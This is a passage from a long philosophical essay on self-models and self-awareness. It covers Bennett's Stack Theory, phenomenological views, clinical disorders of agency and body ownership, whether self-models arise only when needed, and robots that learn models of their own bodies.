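In his third experiment, he calculated the outcome of many such games with random payoffs. Silence and free promises never produced trust. Binding produced it in 44.2% of games when the benefits lasted one round and in 95% when they lasted five, because binding reduces the builder's payoff only once. This result assumes that everybody breaks a promise whenever doing so benefits them. In a variant where some systems are honest by nature, a promise alone produced trust in 63.3% of games, and binding did better only when the benefits lasted at least two rounds.

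The simulation calculates what ideal players would do, and nothing in it has a past or a future self to represent. A builder who reasons through the game does predict what the customer will predict about the builder. But a builder who once tried such an account and got more customers might keep using it without this reasoning. The game therefore supports the claim that trust requires a binding move, but not Bennett's further claim that making the move requires a third-order self.

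### The problem of simple circuits

Too many creatures may qualify for the bottom rung of the ladder. Bennett and colleagues equate the first-order self with reafference, by which they mean the ability to distinguish self-caused input. A single neuron gives a cricket some of this ability, and few people would call that neuron aware of anything. The nematode is an even more awkward case. Bennett and colleagues place it below the housefly because a starving nematode searches at random, whereas a bee can return to food it found earlier. But Crapse and Sommer's survey includes roundworms (nematodes) among the animals with a corollary discharge. If that is enough for a first-order self, the nematode should be on the same rung as the housefly.

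They also write that a first-order self links all of an organism's interventions together and may require a centralised brain with a lasting structure. They could therefore reply that a cricket with separate signals for protecting its hearing and its wind sensors might lack one. But this reply also weakens the case that a housefly has one, because a fly can cancel the visual effects of a turn without connecting that signal to any other.

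*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* traces interest in efference copies to the puzzle of why the visual world looks still when the eyes move. This suggests that such a signal could shape experience without making anyone aware of themselves. A person who glances across a room sees it as steady without noticing that the effect of the eye movement has been cancelled.

### A self that comes before attribution

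Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience from the point of view of the person having it, think self-awareness begins before a creature attributes any causes to its own body. A newborn with a stomach ache may be lying still and causing nothing. If the ache hurts, it already hurts *for* the newborn, who does not have to work out whose ache it is. Dan Zahavi calls this quality "for-me-ness". *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with Shaun Gallagher, defends the view that there is something it is like to undergo a mental process only if the process has this minimal, *pre-reflective* self-consciousness. If so, every creature with experiences has it, including many animals.

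Some people report losing all sense of self during meditation or after taking hallucinogens, which would be a counterexample. Gallagher and Zahavi reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* that these people may have lost only a richer bodily or narrative self. That is possible, but it makes the view hard to test, because almost any report of a missing self could be explained this way.

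Alweiss (2022) objects that an experience of a red bus is only an experience of the bus. It belongs to somebody, but it doesn't follow that the person also senses what it is like for *them* to have it. If she is right, for-me-ness is just the fact that experiences have owners. A system could then have experiences without representing itself as itself, and the attribution claim could still be true if self-awareness means that kind of representation.

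People can turn their attention to their own experiences, and some philosophers infer from this that they must have been conscious of those experiences all along. Barnden (2022), in *Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness*, doubts this, because a mind might also reflect on its states unconsciously, which would require some access to them but not conscious access. His theory relies on *meta-causation*, in which one instance of causation is itself a cause or an effect, as when John's making Bill cry makes Mary angry. He proposes that a process is conscious when its own internal causation has effects within it in the right arrangement. This gives a causal basis for pre-reflective self-consciousness without any representation of a self, but Barnden acknowledges that treating meta-causation as physically real is a radical step.

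### Who has the toothache?

*Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media* quotes a passage from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Blue Book* about someone who feels pain in an arm after an accident, sees a broken arm and mistakes it for their own when it is a neighbour's. Nobody with a toothache could make the same mistake about who has the pain. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker called this *immunity to error through misidentification*. He credited the idea to Wittgenstein, but *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification* (Wiseman, 2019) argues that it isn't in Wittgenstein's work. *Self-Consciousness and Immunity* (2011) explains that Shoemaker thought being aware of a feeling of pain already includes being aware that one feels it oneself.

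The claim that attributing causes to one's own body is enough for self-awareness faces a challenge, because a system that identifies its body by comparing causes might choose the wrong body. If some self-knowledge cannot go wrong in this way, it must have another source.

In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis imagine a robot, JP-B4, which may learn that the robot with a certain description is leaking oil. It must still find out that it fits the description, and learning that from another description would raise the same problem. Some of its information about itself must therefore come without any need for identification. A satellite receiver attached to the robot could provide this by storing its readings directly under "JP-B4", the internal name the robot uses to control its own actions. Even if a reading gave the wrong location, it would still be about JP-B4. A camera that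 sees several robots would not guarantee this.

The guarantee comes from the wiring, and would disappear if an engineer connected another robot's receiver. It requires no experience, and Anderson and Perlis do not offer their account as a theory of consciousness. The feeling of effort in Bennett's example has a similar advantage, because sensors in the learner's arms can't detect effort in anyone else's. The learner can use attribution to find out which events go with that feeling, but the learner's body has already determined whose effort it is.

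### When agency, ownership and self-awareness separate

Illness and injury can remove parts of bodily self-awareness while leaving others. In anarchic hand syndrome, a hand makes smooth, purposeful movements that the person did not intend. It may grasp objects, use tools compulsively or work against the other hand. *Sense of agency in health and disease* mentions a man whose hand seemed to make a movement before he felt a desire to make it. People with the syndrome no longer feel that they cause the hand's movements, but according to *The Role of White Matter Disconnection*, they generally still recognise the hand as part of their own body.

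In delusions of control, which can occur in schizophrenia, people believe that an outside force controls their movements, thoughts or feelings. The psychologist Christopher Frith proposed that their comparator fails, making their own actions feel like someone else's. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* reports some support from eye-movement and force-matching experiments, in which weaker cancellation of self-caused sensations went with stronger symptoms. But *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* calls Frith's theory seminal but outdated, and points out that the comparator mainly serves to correct movements, not to track who made them.

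*Delusions of body control* (Gil Sánchez, Salomón Martínez and Fernández García, 2023) describes a 21-year-old man who went to emergency services three times with strange and painful sensations in his throat, stomach and testicles. He believed other people were causing them in order to harm him. He did not doubt that the pain was his, though he was wrong about its cause.

People also make the opposite error. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes a woman with a paralysed left side who insisted that her left arm worked. When asked to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds seemed satisfied with the result. She apparently attributed to herself a movement that never happened.

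People with *somatoparaphrenia* deny that a limb is theirs and often say it belongs to someone else. A patient known as F.B. believed that her left hand was her niece's. When she was blindfolded and an examiner touched her left hand after telling her he would, she never reported feeling it. When he said he would touch her niece's hand, and touched the same place, she reported feeling it in 70% to 100% of trials. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Experiential ownership and body ownership are different phenomena*, note that on one interpretation F.B. misrepresented who was having the sensation, which would count against Shoemaker. But she said that *she* felt the touch, so a simpler reading is that she was mistaken only about whose hand it was. Two other patients regained feeling in a disowned hand when somebody moved it to their right side, but they still said it was another person's.

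Liang and colleagues looked for the same separation in healthy people. They gave 34 volunteers the rubber hand illusion and asked whether the hand felt like theirs and whether "it was me who felt touched". When the brushstrokes were out of sync, the volunteers had little sense of owning the rubber hand but still agreed strongly that they were the ones who felt touched. In another experiment, they asked 30 people the questions five seconds after the brushing stopped. These people still had some sense of owning the hand but no longer agreed that they were feeling touched. The researchers conclude that each kind of ownership can occur without the other. The first experiment supports this better than the second. Volunteers in the second denied feeling touched because nobody was touching them, and they presumably still knew that they were the ones looking at the hand.

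A viral infection at the age of 19 left a man known as IW with no sense of touch, movement or position below the neck, though he still feels pain and temperature. At first he could not control his movements at all. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* describes how he learned to move again by watching his limbs and planning every action. A head cold can force him to go to bed, because he cannot move without thinking about it. *How Action Shapes Body Ownership Momentarily and Throughout the Lifespan* mentions one patient with a similar loss who initially felt he was floating without a body of his own, and another who often calls her body a "tool" or a "machine", though she evidently knows it is hers.

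These cases are strong evidence that self-awareness does not consist in attributing causes to one's own body, since it survives when the attribution is missing, mistaken or confined to what the person can see. They provide much less evidence about whether self-awareness begins with such attribution, because all these people developed a sense of themselves before they became ill. A child might need attribution to acquire self-awareness but not to keep it. Someone who had never felt their own movements would provide a better test.

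### A subject without a self-model

The causal liability theory in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* does without self-attribution altogether. It sets four conditions for a candidate subject of experience:

- An unbroken chain of physical causes connects its earlier and later states.
- It settles between alternatives itself.
- Each choice changes the conditions under which it makes later ones.
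- No substitute can take over the consequences.

A bolder conjecture is that a system has minimal experience if and only if it meets these conditions. If so, a self-model is neither sufficient nor necessary for experience, because it may describe a self where there is no subject, and a simple creature, perhaps even a bacterium, could meet the conditions without any knowledge of itself. A thermostat would not meet them, since replacing it with another one interrupts no accumulated history.

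The paper describes two identical AI systems, Mirror and Heir. An operator regularly ends Mirror's process and starts a new one from saved data. Heir's process is never replaced, and its mistakes permanently change what it can do. Both may produce the same sentence about fearing the consequences of a decision, but only Heir is a candidate subject.

An experiment on four language models tested part of this idea. In each of 12 trials, the experimenter ended a process and rebuilt it from a saved state, and the new process exactly matched the original's outputs and internal states. The paper concludes that one can copy a computation without transferring its causal history. But the result fits equally well with the view that nothing important was lost, since the experiment's rules specified that the history had ended. The theory also lets a subject move between computers if a physical chain carries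 its state across, and a saved file physically carries a state, so the theory needs a better defence of the difference between moving a subject and replacing it.

The paper acknowledges that something might meet all four conditions and feel nothing, and calls such a thing a "liability zombie". If so, the conditions might still identify candidate subjects, but the conjecture about experience would be false.

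### From self-tags to moral concern

A robot that logs its own motor commands has an intervention tag, but that is little reason to think it has experiences. Even on Bennett's theory, it would also need valence. On Zahavi's view, any experience comes with a minimal self, but a log of commands does not show that the robot has any experience. However, a process without a self-model could still be a subject if causal liability theory is right.

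Many moral views attach particular importance to whether a being's experiences can feel good or bad. A tag records who caused an event, not whether the event feels good or bad. IW can't feel where his legs are, but he can feel pain in them, and that is reason enough not to hurt him.

The theories also have different practical consequences for restoring an AI system from a backup. If only the pattern of information mattered, this would be routine maintenance. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, it might end one subject and start another, even if the restored system reported that it was the same.

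In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) calculate how much such disagreements matter for current language models. Their estimates of the probability of consciousness run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories one favours and how one reads the evidence. They warn that this spread shows how sensitive the estimates are to assumptions and is not an established range. Mistakes in either direction could do harm. People might divert resources from humans and animals to machines that feel nothing, or restrict safety tests to protect those machines. They might also create huge numbers of systems that suffer and have no legal protection. Finding that a system can tell its own actions from other events should change these estimates only to the extent that one already accepts a theory, such as Bennett's, that links this ability to experience.

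## Does a self-model arise only when survival requires it?

Bennett's theory also predicts when a system will learn to pick out its own actions, which is when it needs to. This is the need claim, and it is ambiguous. Someone who holds that a self-model arises only when survival, or some goal, requires it could mean any of four things:

- The *evolutionary reading* is that natural selection builds self-models only where they help creatures survive and reproduce.
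- The *learning reading* is that a learner acquires a self-model only if having one improves its results.
- The *on-call reading* is that a mind with a self-model uses it only when a task calls for it.
- The *stakes reading* is that nothing counts as a self unless something is at stake for it.

Evidence for one reading may be irrelevant to another. A fly that inherits a way of discounting its own turns doesn't have to learn it, so the fly can support the evolutionary reading but not the learning one. If a person learned to model themselves because it was useful, then went on thinking about themselves when it did no good, that would contradict only the on-call reading.

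### Bennett's two preconditions

According to Bennett and colleagues, a learner forms a causal identity only if it meets two conditions. The *scale precondition* is that its vocabulary contains the identity, so that its body can register the difference between acting and watching. The *incentive precondition* is that fitness requires the identity. In the raincoat example, a learner with no feeling in its arms fails the scale precondition. If soaked washing is so bad that the learner should bring the washing in whether it forced the coat on someone or only saw someone wearing it, the learner fails the incentive precondition, because telling the two cases apart would not change what it should do.

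Bennett and colleagues give a survival benefit for every stage of their hierarchy above the lowest, which is a rock. Hard-wired behaviour can be more efficient where the environment is very predictable, and learning lets an animal survive in more varied conditions. A cat benefits from anticipating how its prey will see it, because prey that notices the cat will flee. These benefits are plausible, but they don't show that the abilities wouldn't arise without them.

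The incentive precondition rests on an argument about meaning, which Bennett and colleagues sum up as "death grounds meaning". In Stack Theory, to infer something is to choose one output over others, which requires some outcomes to be better than others. Facts about how the world is cannot rank outcomes. In their view, natural selection can, because it eliminates creatures that behave in some ways and spares those that behave in others. An animal therefore divides the world into whatever things help it anticipate good and bad outcomes, and one of those things may be itself.

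The step from elimination to a ranking of better and worse is doubtful. A river wears away soft rock and leaves hard rock, but neither outcome is better or worse for the rock. Bennett and colleagues could reply that an organism, unlike a rock, acts in ways that keep it going. But then the ranking lies in how the organism works, and the deaths of its ancestors only help explain how it came to work that way.

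### From "if" to "only if"

Bennett's theorem about intervention tags shows that a successful agent tags if tagging is worthwhile. It does not imply the need claim, which is the converse, that an agent tags only if tagging is worthwhile. Similarly, anyone who drives safely through heavy rain uses windscreen wipers, but drivers also use them to clear dust, and sometimes forget to switch them off when the rain stops.

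Another of Bennett and colleagues' results has the same limitation. They prove that their ideal learner will settle on a first-order self if every policy that keeps it viable includes the self-tag, and if the tag alone is enough to keep it viable. The tag is then the weakest viable policy, so a learner that prefers weak policies will choose it. But the first condition simply assumes that survival requires the tag. The second will rarely hold for real animals, since a fly that marks its own movements perfectly must still find food.

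An argument for "only if" needs the further premise that an unnecessary tag costs something. Stack Theory has a theorem that can supply it. Let V be the set of all continuations in which the organism stays viable, and V(π) those that a policy π leaves open. The cost of the policy in bits is

cost(π) = log₂|V| − log₂|V(π)|

Suppose the learner with four words could survive whatever happened, so that all 16 of its statements were viable. A policy that included *effort* would leave only 8 of them open, a loss of log₂ 16 − log₂ 8 = 1 bit. An ideal learner would therefore adopt a category only if viability required it, and this includes a category for itself.

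Unlike an ideal learner, evolution can leave organisms with traits they don't need. Fish that live in dark caves have often lost their eyes, which suggests that selection can remove a trait that uses a lot of energy once it stops being useful. But a trait that uses little energy may persist, and some traits are by-products of others. Blood is red because of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen, and the redness need not be useful itself. The cleaner wrasse's ability to recognise itself in a mirror may also be a by-product.

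That makes the wrasse a possible counterexample to the evolutionary reading, but a defender can reply that selection favoured the underlying abilities. Simulated evolution would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could let digital creatures evolve for many generations in a world where knowing who caused an event never helped them. If most lineages still evolved a self-model, and it was not a side effect of some other useful ability, that would be strong evidence against the evolutionary reading.

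### A camera with nothing to lose

The learning reading is easiest to test on a learner that doesn't need to survive. An example would be a pole-mounted security camera whose motor turns it at random times. An engineer trains a program inside the camera only to predict the next image. The predictions don't affect the motor, and nothing happens to the camera if they are wrong.

Sometimes the whole view shifts sideways. In three cases out of four the motor has turned the camera, and the view stays where it is. In the fourth a gust has rocked the pole, and the view swings back a second later. A program that cannot distinguish these cases does best by giving "stay" a probability of 0.75 every time. Its average error, measured as the surprise of what happens next, is then

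−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits

Suppose the program also receives the motor's electric current. It can eliminate this error by learning to treat a surge in the current as a sign that the camera moved itself. Training that rewards accurate predictions favours programs that learn this, so a pure predictor can acquire an intervention tag with nothing at stake.

The tag could also develop into a small explicit self-model, such as a single stored value for the direction the camera is facing. If the camera can see its pole's shadow and its own reflection in a shop window, that value would help predict how the street, the shadow and the reflection will look.

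One could object that accurate prediction is the program's goal, so the tag arose because a goal required it. This objection keeps the learning reading but drops survival, so the claim is now that a learner acquires a self-model only if the model helps it do whatever its training rewards. All training rewards something, so the claim is much weaker than it first sounded, but it could still be false.

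To test the learning reading, the engineer could train a second camera on a pole so loose that the view also stays where a gust leaves it. Knowing what moved the camera would then no longer improve the program's predictions. If this second program learned to mark its own movements as clearly as the first, that would count against the learning reading. The engineer would also have to examine an untrained copy, because a network can pass on information about the motor's current without learning anything from it.

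### Does it have to be survival?

Bennett and colleagues waver on this point. They state their incentive precondition in terms of fitness, but their theorem about tags in terms of expected utility. They also suggest thinking of a "correct" policy as a fit one, but add in a footnote that it need not always be.

Survival matters in the mathematics only as a way to rank outcomes as better or worse. The learner with the washing saved 0.2 units of effort on average by using a tag. If each unit were instead a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the calculation and the best choice would be the same. The proof about the disadvantage of unnecessary categories would also hold if "viable" meant "winning at chess".

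Evolution favors traits that help genes spread, even if those traits make an individual less likely to survive. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but its sting may protect a hive full of relatives that carry many of the same genes.

Survival may still matter in two ways that the proofs leave out. First, it helps explain where an animal's preferences come from, whereas an engineer chose what the camera's training would reward. Second, survival involves almost everything an animal does. Feeding, fighting and squeezing through gaps all go better if the animal takes account of its own body, so one self-model could help with many tasks. A narrow goal such as predicting images from one pole requires far less of a system. This could explain why animals tend to have richer self-models than simple programs, but the difference would be one of degree.

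### When someone else could have done it

In Friston's version of the claim, the need for a self-model depends on living among similar creatures. He thinks that a person who does so will come to model these others, and that most of the person's model will then be about them. The hypothesis of a self becomes useful because there is now an alternative to it.

The question "me or someone else?" has value only when both answers are possible. If a castaway finds a footprint on the beach and is certain that he is alone, the print must be his, and asking whose it is would tell him nothing. If one print in ten belongs to a visitor, the answer gives him about 0.47 bits of information on average.

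But even when he was alone, the castaway had a reason to distinguish himself from other causes. If he found a broken branch, he might need to know whether he or the wind had broken it. Friston's condition applies to nearly every animal that moves if "another cause" includes the wind, but it is much narrower if the phrase means another agent, because it then concerns a self that is one individual among several. Friston refers to both distinctions, but he seems to have other agents in mind when he asks whether a creature with no grasp of other minds would need the idea of being self-conscious.

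Mario Martinez-Saito makes a similar distinction in *On-off synecdoche*. He argues that living in groups creates a need to represent oneself as an agent, with a model of the world like everyone else's. A creature that could not understand other minds might still have a model of its own body.

J. H. van Hateren (2014), in *Consciousness Results when Communication Modifies the Form of Self-Estimated Fitness*, offers a draft proposal for how a child might acquire the social kind of self. An infant notices that its mother attends to it much as she attends to objects. As the infant's model of her improves, it infers that she has a model of the infant too. Eventually the infant can carry on a sort of dialogue with this model of itself when she isn't there. The result resembles Bennett's second-order self, since the child comes to see itself through someone else.

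An agent that formed an explicit self-model in a world without other agents would be evidence against the broad social claim, and robots that learn the shape of their own bodies are possible examples. They would not refute the narrower claim, because a robot can know the length of its arm without representing itself as one agent among others. Refuting the narrower claim would take an animal or machine that had never met another agent but readily treated itself as one of several agents that could have caused an event.

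### A self on call

Even a very useful self-model might be inactive much of the time. Martinez-Saito distinguishes the physical self, the living person, from the brain's simplified model of that person. He argues that the brain activates the model only when it helps solve a problem. People can wonder why the sun keeps rising without modelling themselves, but they need the model to use a tool or hold a conversation.

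He compares the self-model to a middle manager. Basic drives act as senior management and set goals, such as quenching a thirst. Lower levels of the brain make many small corrections without involving the manager, who has to work out how to meet the goals when something unexpected happens. Each activation of the self-model typically lasts a few hundred milliseconds. He likens consciousness to a television that is always on, with a viewer who comes and goes. He suggests that life seems continuous to us because each activation includes a summary of the past.

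Martinez-Saito's main evidence is that people tend to notice a mismatch between their intended and actual movements only when it is large. A walker adapts to uneven pavement without thinking, but after stumbling starts to place each foot with care. This suggests that awareness increases when predictions fail. It doesn't show that the walker had no self-model before the stumble. The brain has to use information about the walker's own movements to correct them, so every step involves some self-distinction. Martinez-Saito's account is therefore more plausible for explicit self-models than for implicit ones.

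*Flow* is a good test case. In flow, a skilled person becomes absorbed in a demanding task and feels in control without effort. People often report losing their sense of self, and one climber described the experience as "almost like an egoless thing". This is puzzling, because a climber in flow controls their body unusually well. If a sense of self comes from matching actions with their predicted results, flow should strengthen it.

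In *Forgetting ourselves in flow* (2024), Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues argue that people in flow lose only part of their self-awareness. They stop thinking of themselves as objects, so they no longer describe themselves ("I am a good climber") or picture themselves in the past or future. One dancer said that flow meant not having to think a few steps ahead. They keep a pre-reflective awareness of the body as the thing that is acting, and of its skill.

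They explain the loss in terms of active inference. The brain assigns high confidence to its predictions of how the actions will unfold and feel. The task takes up all the person's attention, leaving none for imagining alternatives, which is when much of our thinking about ourselves happens. Someone planning a holiday, for example, often pictures themselves on the beach.

Some climbers report thinking about themselves least when their lives may depend on the next move. These reports fit badly with the idea that danger produces a self-model, at least a reflective one. But they may be unreliable, because climbers give them afterwards, and someone who wasn't thinking about themselves at the time may struggle to say what was missing.

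Flow is also hard for two of the theories to explain. Martinez-Saito holds that what looks like unconsciousness is really the absence of the self-model. People in flow are intensely conscious, so on his account part of the model, presumably the bodily part, must still be running. Friston suggested in 2018 that a person's level of consciousness depends on how far their model extends into the future. Flow shortens planning without making people drowsy, so if he is right, the level must depend on something besides how far ahead they plan.

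The reflective self might disappear in flow because the person doesn't need it, as Martinez-Saito's account implies, or because the task crowds it out, as Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues propose. An easy task would help to separate these explanations, such as driving along a familiar road, where the driver makes few errors and has attention to spare. The driver should rarely think about themselves if self-models arise only when needed, but should do so more often if it is demanding tasks that crowd those thoughts out. Drivers do seem to spend quiet journeys planning their weekends and replaying arguments.

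A defender of the on-call reading can count planning a weekend as a use of the self-model, but lying awake over an embarrassing remark made ten years ago is harder to count as one. If self-related thought often continues when it solves nothing, the strict on-call reading is false. Its defender could still claim that a self-model switches on when the brain treats it as needed, rightly or wrongly. To refute that, researchers would have to find an explicit self-model that stayed equally active whether or not anything had signalled a problem.

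### Selves with something at stake

The stakes reading is about what a self is, not when one appears. On this reading, the security camera has no self because nothing matters to it, even if it has a variable that tracks the direction it faces.

Van Hateren (2018), in *A theory of consciousness*, gives one account of how things could come to matter. He defines an organism's *fitness* roughly as its expected success in surviving and reproducing, which changes from moment to moment. When fitness is high, the organism has little reason to change what it is doing. When fitness is low and no known remedy works, it does better to try random changes, because staying the same may soon kill it. But an organism can't observe its own fitness, only estimate it. Van Hateren writes the true value as f = Fw and the estimate as x = Xu, where w is everything relevant in the world, including the organism itself,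 and u is the much smaller part that it can sense. F is the process that turns w into fitness, and X is the process that turns u into the estimate.

A hypothetical example shows how the estimate helps. Suppose an animal can have either a bad habit or a good one. When it has the bad habit, its estimate of how well it is doing is low, so it switches to the good one with probability 0.5 each day. When it has the good habit, it switches back with probability 0.1 each day. In the long run, it has the good habit on 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, of days, without needing to know which habit is better. If it switched at the same rate regardless of the estimate, it would have the good habit on 50% of days.

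Van Hateren concludes that a high estimate of its own fitness is a real goal of the organism, and he calls the way the organism forms this estimate its *intrinsic meaning*. He does not count high fitness itself as a goal, because it is only the outcome of an outside process. He therefore rejects the idea that death is enough to ground meaning. He argues that in plain Darwinian evolution life and death simply happen, and that value appears only when an organism estimates its own prospects and acts on the estimate. Bennett and colleagues also think an organism must respond to what is good or bad for it, so they and van Hateren disagree partly about where the value comes from.

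The estimate is about the organism, so it is a kind of self-model. But van Hateren thinks it is spread throughout the body and nervous system, so in most creatures it would be implicit. His argument that only living things have intrinsic meaning is less convincing. He writes that dependence on fitness is probably the only way real estimation can arise and last *in nature*, but an engineer could build a robot that estimated how long it would keep working and varied its behaviour more as the estimate fell.

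Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), gives a different reason for linking minds to life. *Biological naturalism* is his term for the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them need be. In his account, the brain uses predictions about a coffee cup mainly to find out what is there, but it uses predictions about blood pressure or temperature mainly to keep them within safe limits. He thinks that emotion and the sense of being a self arise from this regulation of the body, which would explain why emotions feel good or bad.

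Seth then argues that this regulation extends down to individual cells. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and boundary, a process called *autopoiesis*, whereas a car factory makes cars but not itself. Even a neuron's firing may partly serve to stop harmful chemicals from building up inside it. If so, we cannot separate what a brain does from the work of keeping it alive as cleanly as we can separate a program from the computer that runs it. Seth concludes that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though it need not be made of carbon.

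This claim is about consciousness, not self-models in general. Seth accepts that a good enough simulation of intelligence can count as intelligence, because intelligence is largely about what a system does. By the same reasoning, an ordinary computer could have a self-model that guided its behaviour, even if it felt nothing.

Other writers accept some of Seth's position but doubt that it rules out artificial stakes. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but points out that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, cites unexpected abilities in very simple systems and hybrids of evolved and engineered material. It concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. Godfrey-Smith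 (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to base it on prediction. If Godfrey-Smith is right, life could matter to consciousness for a reason other than prediction.

These replies leave open what would make a stake real. Seth observes that simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Likewise, a number labelled "energy" in a computer game doesn't feed anyone. But suppose the computer permanently deletes a program when that number reaches zero. The deletion is real, and the program can avoid it only by acting well. Seth could reply that the program still doesn't build or repair the hardware it runs on, and that anyone could edit the rule that causes its "death". A defender of artificial stakes could answer that a cow has something to lose even though a farmer decides when it dies. But the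 cow has a body to maintain whatever the farmer decides, and on Seth's view the program doesn't.

If the stakes reading is a claim about what the word "self" means, it is hard to refute by observation. Suppose a machine with nothing at stake could recognise itself under an unfamiliar description, as Oedipus eventually did, and adjust all its plans accordingly. If it did this as well as any animal, it would show that a system can represent itself as itself without having anything at stake. Someone could still refuse to call the machine a self, but that would be a choice about how to use the word.

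Seth's claim about consciousness is easier to test, because he wants to use facts about living bodies to explain, predict and control features of experience. The case for tying consciousness to life would be much weaker if researchers could explain those features just as well from patterns of neural signalling, and if staying alive mattered only because it kept the signals going.

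## Do robots and game-playing programs form self-models with nothing at stake?

Robotics laboratories have built machines much like the imaginary security camera, which learned to mark its own movements only because this helped it predict images. A robot arm bolted to a bench doesn't need to eat or avoid predators, but it can learn a detailed model of its own body if engineers train it to. By contrast, programs that learn to play video games are rewarded only for their score, and not directly for identifying which figure on the screen they control.

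### How a robot learns the shape of its body

Engineers usually give a robot an exact description of its body. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) explains that the robot's method had two loops. One selected an action for the robot to perform, and the other searched for the models of the body that best predicted the measured result. An action is most informative when the candidate models predict different results. If one model includes a working fourth leg and another doesn't, the robot should push with that leg and measure whether its body tilts. After losing a leg, the robot updated its model and used it to find another way of walking.

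Lipson's group later developed models of a robot's whole shape. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) moved a four-jointed arm at random while five depth cameras recorded it. They collected 7,888 poses over more than 17 hours. A neural network then learned a function that takes a point in space and the arm's joint angles, and equals zero when the point lies on the arm's surface. The function therefore gives the arm's shape in any pose, including poses the arm has never taken. Its predictions were accurate to about 1% of the workspace.

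The robot can use this function to plan before it moves. To touch a ball, the planning program searches for joint angles that bring f close to zero at points on the ball. To avoid a block, it rejects any pose in which the arm would overlap the block. In 100 simulated tasks that required both, the program produced 95 paths that it classed as safe, and 92 of these reached the ball without a collision.

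Chen and colleagues also reused part of the trained network to predict the position of the arm's tip. Its average error was about 0.5 centimetres, compared with 1.3 centimetres for an identical network trained from scratch for this task. The arm therefore had an explicit self-model, which it could use for more than one task.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. (The journal version appeared in 2025.) Their network takes a point in space and the four joint angles, and gives two numbers: a density σ, which is high if the arm fills that point, and a visibility α, which is high if the camera can see it. To predict a pixel, the program takes 64 points along the camera's line of sight and adds up the products:

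pixel = Σ σα

Suppose the line passes through an empty point, a point on the near side of the arm and a point on the far side. The empty point adds 0 because its density is 0, and the near point adds 1 × 1. The far point adds 1 × 0 because the near side hides it. The pixel is 1, so the arm should appear there. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted silhouette and the real one:

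L = (1/N) Σ (predicted pixel − real pixel)²

Each image had 100 × 100 pixels, so N is 10,000. Most pixels were black, and at first the network tended to get stuck predicting a completely black image. The researchers restarted training when this happened, and began with the centre of the image, where the arm was.

They used 10,000 images to train and tune the network and another 2,000 to test it. It made smaller errors than a simple rule that picked the training image with the most similar joint angles, so it had done more than memorise poses. With the model, the arm could trace a spiral in the air and steer around obstacles.

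### Repairing the model after damage

Chen and colleagues disconnected one of their arm's motors, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees. The model's prediction error rose sharply, showing that something had changed. The program then searched for the joint angles that best explained the arm's observed shape. For every command, the best match put the same joint at about 90 degrees, which identified the broken motor. When the researchers instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the arm's shape must have changed. This diagnosis relied on the researchers' assumption that a broken motor and a changed shape were the only possible faults. About 50 new observations and eight minutes of training brought the model up to date.

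Hu and colleagues replaced one link of their robot arm with a bent one, and further training on images of the bent arm made the model's predictions accurate again. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a walking robot with an outward-facing camera. After the researchers fitted a damaged hind leg, a second network estimated from the camera's images how the robot had actually moved. The self-model then retrained until its predictions matched these estimates.

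Robots can also recover from damage without an explicit self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with *control adaptation*, in which a robot searches directly for movements that work. Self-modelling needs a lot of data but can cope with very large changes, whereas control adaptation often assumes that the damaged robot still resembles an earlier simulation.

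The robots with visual self-models also had a lot of help. Hu and colleagues painted the robot arms black and blue, put them against a plain background, and used a colour filter to extract the silhouettes. They also wrote the geometry of the first two joints into the model. Chen and colleagues cropped their recordings to a region around the arm. In both cases, people determined which object in view was the robot's body before the robot learned what that body was like. Bennett's definition of causal identity has a similar gap, because it starts from episodes that somebody has already sorted.

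Researchers could easily make the task harder by placing a second, identical arm in view and moving it independently. The network could predict the first arm from the joint angles, but could predict only a blur for the second. That difference would identify the robot's own body without anyone having labelled it in advance.

### Which figure am I?

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues treat this problem as central to having a self. In a 2022 working paper, they describe a minimal self as a representation of one's body at a place and time, tagged as the agent taking the actions. They call working this out *self-orienting*.

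Their published study, *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), used several simple video games in which more than one figure could be the player. The 124 human players had to find out which figure they controlled to play effectively, and they did this nearly optimally. The researchers also tested well-known *deep reinforcement learning* programs, which use neural networks to learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. These programs excel at much more complex games but were far from optimal at these.

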